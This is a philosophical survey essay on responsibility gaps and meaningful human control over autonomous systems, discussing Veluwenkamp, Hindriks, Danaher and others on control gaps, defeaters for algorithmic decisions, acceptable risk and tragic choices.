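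Designers could also limit the reasons a car takes into account. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including Veluwenkamp, propose a "moral operational design domain", which sets explicit moral boundaries for a system's operation. Kozlovski suggests that such boundaries could keep a car off lawns except in emergencies and leave the choice of destination to the passenger.

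On either approach, someone other than the passenger will usually have to decide in advance which facts the car will treat as reasons. Humans remain in control, but much of that control moves from users to designers and regulators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, because they require only that the reasons be those of some human involved. People who took "human control" to mean control by the passenger may feel misled.

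### Whose reasons are they?

The second half of Veluwenkamp's paper argues that the tracking condition has a further problem:

1. An account of meaningful human control should make it possible to tell who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing this responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play an important role in attributing responsibility.
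4. So meaningful human control is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances, whereas an agent-relative reason depends on who the agent is. If Alida should visit a woman because the woman is her mother, her reason is agent-relative. If she should go because the visit would produce happiness, her reason is agent-neutral, and she would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, since everyone ought to maximise happiness. Many deontologists disagree, because they think each person has a reason not to steal even if one theft would prevent several thefts by other people.

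Veluwenkamp supports step 1 by going back to Sparrow. A weapon that always minimised casualties might behave well, but knowing this would not help anyone find out who was responsible for an unjust killing. Step 2 reflects what advocates of the framework have written, for instance that drivers are fully responsible to the extent that a vehicle responds to their intentions. For step 3, the controversial one, Veluwenkamp argues that if utilitarianism is true, every reason for the operator is also a reason for the designer, so no set of reasons belongs to only one of them. Motivating reasons would avoid the problem, because each person's beliefs and desires are their own, but Veluwenkamp rejects them in the first half of the paper.

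Veluwenkamp thinks advocates of meaningful human control have three options. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then they must reject many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, but then theories of individual responsibility no longer support their view. Or they can give up step 2 and let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, which is the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

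Step 3 is too strong, because people in different roles are in different circumstances, so some reasons belong to the operator and not to the designer. When a pedestrian steps into the road, a safety driver can brake, but the designer, who is asleep at home, cannot. Only the driver has a reason to brake, according to the principle "reason implies can", which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use against responsibility gaps. The designer had a reason to test the sensors a year earlier. A utilitarian can accept all this and add that giving people fixed duties has good results.

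This does not rescue the tracking condition, however. The car has to respond to the pedestrian, and protecting the pedestrian's life is both the driver's reason to brake and the designer's reason to test. If the car fails to respond, one still has to ask who could have done what and who knew what, and those questions belong to tracing. The same difficulty arises if reasons are agent-relative. Suppose the driver and the designer each have a duty not to kill anyone themselves. A car that avoids pedestrians helps both of them do their duty, so one cannot tell from its behaviour which of them is in control. Denying agent-neutrality would therefore achieve little, because it is not the main source of the problem. This makes Veluwenkamp's preferred option look even better.

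That option also gives the right result for the commander who launches the unlawful attack, because the attack traces back to her whether or not the weapon tracks normative reasons. Tracking then becomes a standard for how a system should behave rather than a test of who is to blame.

The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility among many. Nor does it require an operator at the moment of harm. Wood (2025) argues that a weapon can select and attack targets without human input at the time and still leave clear lines of responsibility, if people set its targeting parameters and operating limits beforehand.

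### When reasons do not settle what to do

Even a system that tracked every relevant normative reason might be unable to determine what to recommend. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, and often it does not.

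Engineers could give each reason a numerical weight and add up the weights, but Kozlovski objects that this would invent a unit of measurement that may not exist. An army officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation when deciding whether to negotiate or punish. Kozlovski thinks it absurd that a calculation could reveal the best response.

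This is a bigger problem for explanation than for blame. Suppose a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A when choosing patient B would be equally defensible. The doctor who follows the recommendation does nothing wrong. Kozlovski accepts that, for blame, it may be enough to know that the system did not rely on clearly bad reasons. But the doctor may also have to justify the choice to patient B, and citing patient A's age is not enough if several other factors favour B. She needs to know which trade-offs the designers built into the system.

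One response comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people can commit to an option and thereby create a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski leaves open whether this would help with AI systems. If Chang is right, users' motives should have a larger role than Veluwenkamp gives them, because a system that helps people choose a career should follow their commitments when their other reasons don't settle the choice. It is less clear that a doctor's personal commitments should decide who gets an organ, and a hospital might do better with a lottery or a published rule.

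### People who only approve the output

Many organisations keep a person involved by having someone approve the system's recommendations. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a recruiter who rejects an applicant called April on the recommendation of the company's software. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good grounds for trusting it. He knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. Blame requires that a person knew or should have known what was wrong with the action, so Herbert is not directly to blame, although he made the final decision.

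Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, call users like Herbert "epistemically dependent" on a system, meaning that they have difficulty verifying its output independently. Sometimes they lack the time. Recruiters who use HireVue, a system that scores recorded job interviews, could watch the recordings themselves but are usually too busy. Making the system more transparent does not always help. If a program decides by flipping a coin, its user may understand it perfectly and still not know whether the output is correct.

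Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that designers build systems that look for defeaters and show them to the user. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the output is false, and an *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in the case at hand. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the crew mistook it for a military aircraft. The commercial flight schedule was a rebutting defeater. An operator had also forgotten to reset the range of the identification system, so it picked up a different plane at a nearby base. A warning about the range setting would have been an undercutting defeater.

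The difference can be stated in terms of probability, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow their definitions from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen. Let H be the hypothesis that the aircraft is military, E the system's identification of it as military, and D the defeater. D is rebutting if it makes H less likely both by itself and in combination with E:

p(H | D) < p(H) and p(H | E & D) < p(H | E)

An undercutting defeater reduces the support that E gives to H. Kotzen's preferred measure of this support, given background knowledge K, is

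log [ p(E | H & K) / p(E | not-H & K) ]

Suppose the system is normally twenty times as likely to report "military" for a military aircraft as for an airliner. Once the crew learn that it is reading the wrong plane, the report is equally likely whether the approaching plane is military or an airliner. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 and its logarithm to 0, so the report no longer supports the hypothesis (H) that the approaching plane is military. But the crew still have no evidence that the plane is an airliner.

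Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think that the crew were to blame because the conflicting information was readily available, whereas a recruiter with no time to check is not so clearly to blame. This seems harsh on the crew. The ship's sharp turns had thrown the flight documents across the command centre, and the data showing that the plane was climbing, not descending to attack, appeared on screens far from those showing its flight path. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp themselves say that the conflicting information was too difficult to obtain in practice.

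Their main case is the Dutch tax agency, which in 2013 began using an algorithm to give benefits applications a risk score. The algorithm wrongly marked many people with dual nationality as potential fraudsters, and the affair played an important part in the Dutch cabinet's resignation in 2021. An official decided whether to investigate each applicant, but managers deliberately gave officials as little information as possible at this stage, showing them only whether the system had labelled the application suspicious. Officials could examine the details once they opened an investigation, but this took a long time. They often took a very critical view of flagged applicants, and small errors could lead to penalties.

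The agency could have given its officials several kinds of defeater. The software could have checked whether changing only the applicant's nationality would alter the result, and warned the official if so. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call this a rebutting defeater, though it seems closer to an undercutting one, since it casts doubt on the label without showing that the applicant is honest. The software could also have flagged applications that were unlike its training data. The fraud that prompted the system involved fake addresses, so several years of tax payments from a registered address would have been evidence of honesty. Applicants could have sent in further evidence themselves.

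Nobody tried these measures at the agency, so it is uncertain how much they would have helped. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that checking defeaters takes time, and that officials might struggle to weigh conflicting information and sometimes make worse decisions. Fraudsters also change their methods, so a sign of honesty can become useless.

Officials who saw only the label had a good excuse for many of their mistakes. The managers who chose to keep them ignorant are better candidates for blame, though their fault was indirect. Giving the officials defeaters would remove part of their excuse, which is fair only if they can act on what they learn. In a 2025 paper on "operator contestability", Veluwenkamp and Buijsman argue that designers have a duty to enable operators to challenge a system's decisions. Operators need access to the relevant normative reasons, and the authority and mental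 capacity to act on them. A recruiter who sees a warning about bias but may not overrule the software lacks control over the decision, as does a driver warned half a second before a crash.

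## Can the underlying problem be avoided, and would any responsibility gap be desirable?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real danger with autonomous machines is poor control, not the absence of someone to blame. They say an agent has a "control gap" if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. By moral control they mean responsiveness to moral reasons. A delivery drone that can set down a parcel in any garden but cannot tell a child from a flowerpot has plenty of causal control but far too little moral control. It should imitate moral control by flying as if the child matters, even if it doesn't understand why.

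How much moral control an agent needs depends on the risk to other people. The drunk driver has a control gap from the moment he sets off, because he is far too dangerous to others. The sober driver with the sun in her eyes has no control gap, because her driving, though risky like all driving, was no riskier than is morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks generalise from these cases and say that an agent has a control gap if and only if it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk.

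A control gap can therefore exist before any accident. The drunk driver may get home without hitting anyone, and the drone may land safely for a year because no child was ever in the garden. Companies can have control gaps too, for instance when a firm grows so fast that its management structure no longer suits it.

The two definitions don't always agree. If the drone's battery sometimes catches fire in flight, that may well be an unacceptable risk, but it has little to do with how the drone responds to reasons. The definition in terms of risk is more useful for deciding what to fix.

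Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if an accident is blameless, the risk was acceptable, but whether this is true also depends on what "risk" means. It is doubtful for a self-driving car with a deadly fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. If "risk" means how often the car would actually kill people, the risk was much too high, although nobody was to blame. If it means how dangerous the car was as far as anyone could tell, their claim holds, but then the car had no control gap until someone found the fault. The first reading seems better, because the fault is a reason to recall the cars whether or not anyone could have known about it.

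### Who has to close a control gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a "duty of moral control" to prevent control gaps and close any that exist. Moral agents bear this duty for themselves, so someone who has to drive home should not get drunk. For machines, the duty falls on their enablers. Designers, engineers and manufacturers answer for how a drone works, for example, and regulators for whether and where it may fly. Other institutions, such as local governments that maintain roads, also shape the conditions in which machines operate.

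An enabler who neglects this duty is directly to blame for the neglect, even if nothing goes wrong, and indirectly to blame for any accident that results. The neglect can also excuse the people involved in the accident. In one of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's examples, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The staff running the plant that day are involved in the accident, but checking those measures is not their job.

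Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe this as a second-order duty to make sure that the artificial agent is in a position to fulfil its first-order obligations. But it is hard to see how a drone can have obligations if it cannot respond to moral reasons, any more than a two-year-old can. It would be simpler to say that the enablers have an ordinary duty not to expose people to excessive risk. Nothing else in the account seems to depend on the more complicated version.

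### Four ways to make a drone safe enough

The most ambitious way to close the drone's control gap is to make the drone a moral agent. It would recognise that a child in the garden is a reason not to land, and act on that reason. No drone can do this. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also wonder in a note whether a machine with full moral agency might have a weak or bad will. The method is more promising for companies, which many philosophers already regard as moral agents.

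Christian List would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the representatives are already moral agents, and that List's requirement does not address the shortfall in control. For example, knowing whom to sue would not by itself stop an autonomous delivery system from dropping parcels on cyclists.

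A second method is to give a remote pilot meaningful human control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take this idea from the debate about responsibility gaps, but they use it to prevent accidents rather than to ensure that someone can be blamed for them. The pilot must understand how the drone works and be able to intervene in time. One person watching forty drones would probably not have this kind of control.

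This method requires an operator, so it works only for machines that are not fully autonomous. In 2024, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wrote that fully autonomous machines operating effectively across many areas were "rare if not non-existent". Since then, AI agents have begun to carry out long tasks with little supervision, at least in software. When nobody supervises an agent, its enablers have to rely more on the two remaining methods, which reduce how much moral control the agent needs.

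One of these is safety engineering. Engineers can add barriers that prevent an accident, such as a sensor that stops the drone from descending when something warm is below it, or barriers that limit the damage, such as a parachute. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that companies already control their staff in similar ways, for example with software that caps the financial risks an employee can take.

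The other method is social control, which changes the circumstances in which the drone operates. A regulator might require drones to keep a certain distance from built-up areas, or the industry might agree on its own rules. The two methods overlap when the law requires a safety device. In the extreme case, the rules leave the owner almost no discretion.

These last two methods are the easiest to implement, since neither requires a more intelligent drone. But they can also defeat the drone's purpose, because a drone that has to stay away from houses cannot deliver many parcels. How much of its usefulness people should give up depends on how much risk is acceptable.

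### How much risk is acceptable?

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that, on this account, a machine is admissible once it makes fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this, because the standard for machines may be higher. We might forgive flaws that are part of being human, but not comparable flaws in a machine if those flaws are not intrinsic to it.

This is a sensible reply. Suppose scooter couriers seriously injure ten bystanders per million deliveries, and drones injure only four. If a cheap parachute would reduce the four to one, a company that leaves it out exposes people to an unacceptable risk, even though its drones are safer than scooters.

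Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also make a point about blame that this reply does not address. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does something wrong, so it is unclear why a machine's good record should turn its wrongs into accidents. The best answer is that the employee, unlike the drone, is a moral agent whom people can blame for the particular thing she did. The drone's makers built and released it, and its good record is evidence that they were right to do so.

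Deciding who should set the acceptable level of risk is harder. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks leave standards to regulators and note that manufacturers often take part in the testing. But a regulator can be too lenient, so a risk is not morally acceptable just because the regulator allows it. We also cannot determine whether a risk is acceptable by asking whether people would be to blame for an accident, because on this account blame depends on whether the risk was acceptable. The account therefore needs an independent standard, which the 2024 paper does not provide.

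Simpson and Müller's tolerance level is a reasonable place to start, because it takes into account how the risk is distributed. That matters a good deal for delivery drones, since customers get their parcels faster while much of the danger falls on people who merely live under the flight path. Those people have a strong claim to a say, which comparing accident rates does not give them.

### Two replacements for the old concept

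In 2025, Veluwenkamp examined how philosophers of technology and of social groups had defined responsibility gaps, and concluded that the current concept is defective. Veluwenkamp would revise it by distinguishing two more precise concepts: *epistemic responsibility gaps*, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and *control misalignments*, where control is wrongly distributed.

Suppose the drone drops a parcel on a cyclist. The manufacturer blames the company that supplied the maps, that company blames the courier firm, and the flight log is missing. Someone was negligent, but nobody can find out who. This is an epistemic responsibility gap, and a better flight recorder might have prevented it. Now suppose the courier firm's dispatcher saw the drone swerving all morning but had no authority to ground it, while the engineers who could have grounded it saw nothing. This looks like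 a control misalignment. The remedy is to let the dispatcher ground the drone or to show the engineers what the dispatcher sees.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's 2024 claim that there are no responsibility gaps is compatible with Veluwenkamp's 2025 claim that there are epistemic ones. The 2024 claim covered only what they call the "metaphysical" conception, on which responsibility itself is lacking, and they allowed that other conceptions could be useful. They also distinguished the supposed gap from the practical difficulty of assigning blame when algorithms are opaque or many people share the work, since someone can be negligent even if nobody can find out who.

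Someone who agrees with Matthias may feel that this changes the subject. In the example of the lift that strands an executive, investigators could uncover every fact about the lift and its makers and still find no one to blame. Matthias was therefore not describing an epistemic responsibility gap. Control misalignment is closer to what he described, since he thought that makers and users were losing control to machines. The name could also mislead, because people who hear that epistemic responsibility gaps are real may well conclude that responsibility gaps are real, which Veluwenkamp denies.

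### Letting machines make tragic choices

Most of this debate assumes that a responsibility gap would be bad. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome one. He uses the term more loosely, without requiring that blame be fitting, for cases where a machine brings about an outcome that people could once have attributed to a responsible agent but no longer can.

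Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves one unfulfilled. For example, a doctor has two dying patients, aged eighty and fifty, and can save only one. Some philosophers deny that this is a real dilemma, because nobody can have an obligation to do the impossible, or because saving more years of life is the better option.

Danaher replies with Bernard Williams's argument that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. Someone who believes they married on a Friday, and then learns it was a Saturday, just drops the first belief. But someone who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, may still want to go to New York. If Williams is right, the doctor's obligation to the patient who died does not disappear. Those who find this unconvincing may still accept that doctors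 are often unsure whether they chose correctly, and that the uncertainty itself is a burden. Danaher thinks this weaker claim is enough for his purposes.

People facing such choices may persuade themselves that nothing was lost, or accept responsibility and live with the guilt. They may also hand the decision to someone else, but then that person suffers instead. Danaher mentions the content moderators who look at traumatic material so that Facebook users don't have to. He assumes that a machine feels no distress. If a hospital lets a program decide, and nobody then insists on tracing responsibility back to the staff, the burden is reduced rather than just passed to someone else.

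One could object that the managers are still responsible for delegating the choice. Ezio Di Nucci argues that they lose no responsibility, since they would have been responsible if they had made the allocation themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be justified and blameless even if the resulting choice is tragic. Two farmers, for example, might take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator to avoid settling it themselves. More importantly, Danaher thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not a machine was involved.

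That last reply makes Danaher's view much less radical than it sounds. If the doctor made a defensible choice, blame was never fitting. The program may spare the doctor guilt and unfair accusations, but it does not remove any deserved blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could accept all of this and refuse to call it a responsibility gap.

Danaher concedes that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions, so they need to keep some hard choices for themselves. He also concedes that dishonest organisations may describe an ordinary choice as tragic to avoid answering for it, and he wants an open discussion before anyone delegates. He proposes that social insurance funds compensate those who suffer significant and unexpected harm.

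Danaher also admits that a machine can make a tragic choice more painful. Programmers who want a risk score for defendants to be fair must choose between standards of fairness that no score can meet at once, whereas a judge can leave the compromise vague. He answers that designers might sometimes prefer an opaque system that hides how it weighs the options. This is the least attractive part of his proposal, because although the opacity spares the doctor, the dead patient's family may want to know why the program chose someone else, and nobody will be able to tell them.

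### Is it bad for people to do wrong?

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) defend some responsibility gaps by arguing that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. This argument does not depend on dilemmas or on anyone's feelings. They ask whether a government should use officials or an AI system to decide who receives financial aid, if both make equally many mistakes of the same kinds. Many people would choose the officials, because someone can then be held responsible. Munch and colleagues think that this is also a reason against choosing them. They adopt Himmelreich's definition of a gap and assume, for the sake of argument, that such gaps exist.

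Wrongdoing is often bad for the wrongdoer because of what follows, such as guilt or the loss of a job. The philosopher Victor Tadros makes the more controversial claim that it is bad for them even if nothing follows. Suppose your daughter Anna and another woman, Dora, are in hospital with similar injuries after a fight in which one attacked and the other only defended herself. You would presumably hope that Anna was not the attacker. Munch and colleagues think you should still hope so even if both women died and nobody but you would ever find out who the attacker was. If they are right, attacking Dora would have made Anna's life go worse simply because it was wrong.

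They apply this to Smith and Jones, two racists who screen job applications and reject black candidates. Smith enjoys it and Jones no longer cares. Neither faces a dilemma or feels any burden, so Danaher's argument does not apply to them. Replacing them with software would still stop them from doing further wrong, which would be better for them too. Even if this is true, it is a very small part of the case for replacing them, because the applicants' interests matter much more than Smith's moral record.

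An official who decides correctly also does something good, and automation would remove that as well. Munch and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument but think that wrong decisions can count for more. Imagine that each correct decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and each wrong one −10. Making two correct decisions would then be exactly as good as making three correct ones and rejecting one candidate out of racial prejudice, since both add up to +20. Most people would surely prefer the first. Even if the values were equal, they say, an official who was right only four times in ten would do worse than a machine, which scores 0 because nobody is responsible for its decisions:

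(0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −10) = −2 per decision

Humans come out ahead on the same calculation whenever they are right more than half the time. An official who is right nine times in ten scores +8 per decision. The machine would come out ahead only if a wrong decision were more than nine times as bad for the official as a correct one is good. That is conceivable for racist rejections, but not for the honest mistakes of a conscientious official, which may not be blameworthy at all.

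Munch and colleagues claim only to have found one reason in favour of automation, which other reasons may outweigh. They acknowledge that victims need redress and explanations, and that knowing who was responsible can help prevent further errors. They also grant that taking decisions away from doctors for their own good might be paternalistic, since many doctors find meaning in making difficult decisions well.

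Their argument does not depend entirely on the existence of responsibility gaps. In a note, they say that if Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right, the argument instead supports the view that some blameless harms are desirable. The 2024 paper by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks does not discuss either case for welcoming gaps, but their view suggests that a blameless harm may be acceptable for the sake of a useful machine, provided that the risk was acceptable. It also suggests that sparing people guilt or wrongdoing would not justify an excessive risk.

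Suppose a hospital uses a program to allocate ventilators. If the managers have tested it carefully and it chooses among patients in a defensible way, they need not blame themselves for the death of a patient whom a doctor might have saved. But if the program systematically puts disabled patients last for no good reason, it has a control gap. Managers who knew or should have known this are to blame, even if each individual choice was tragic.
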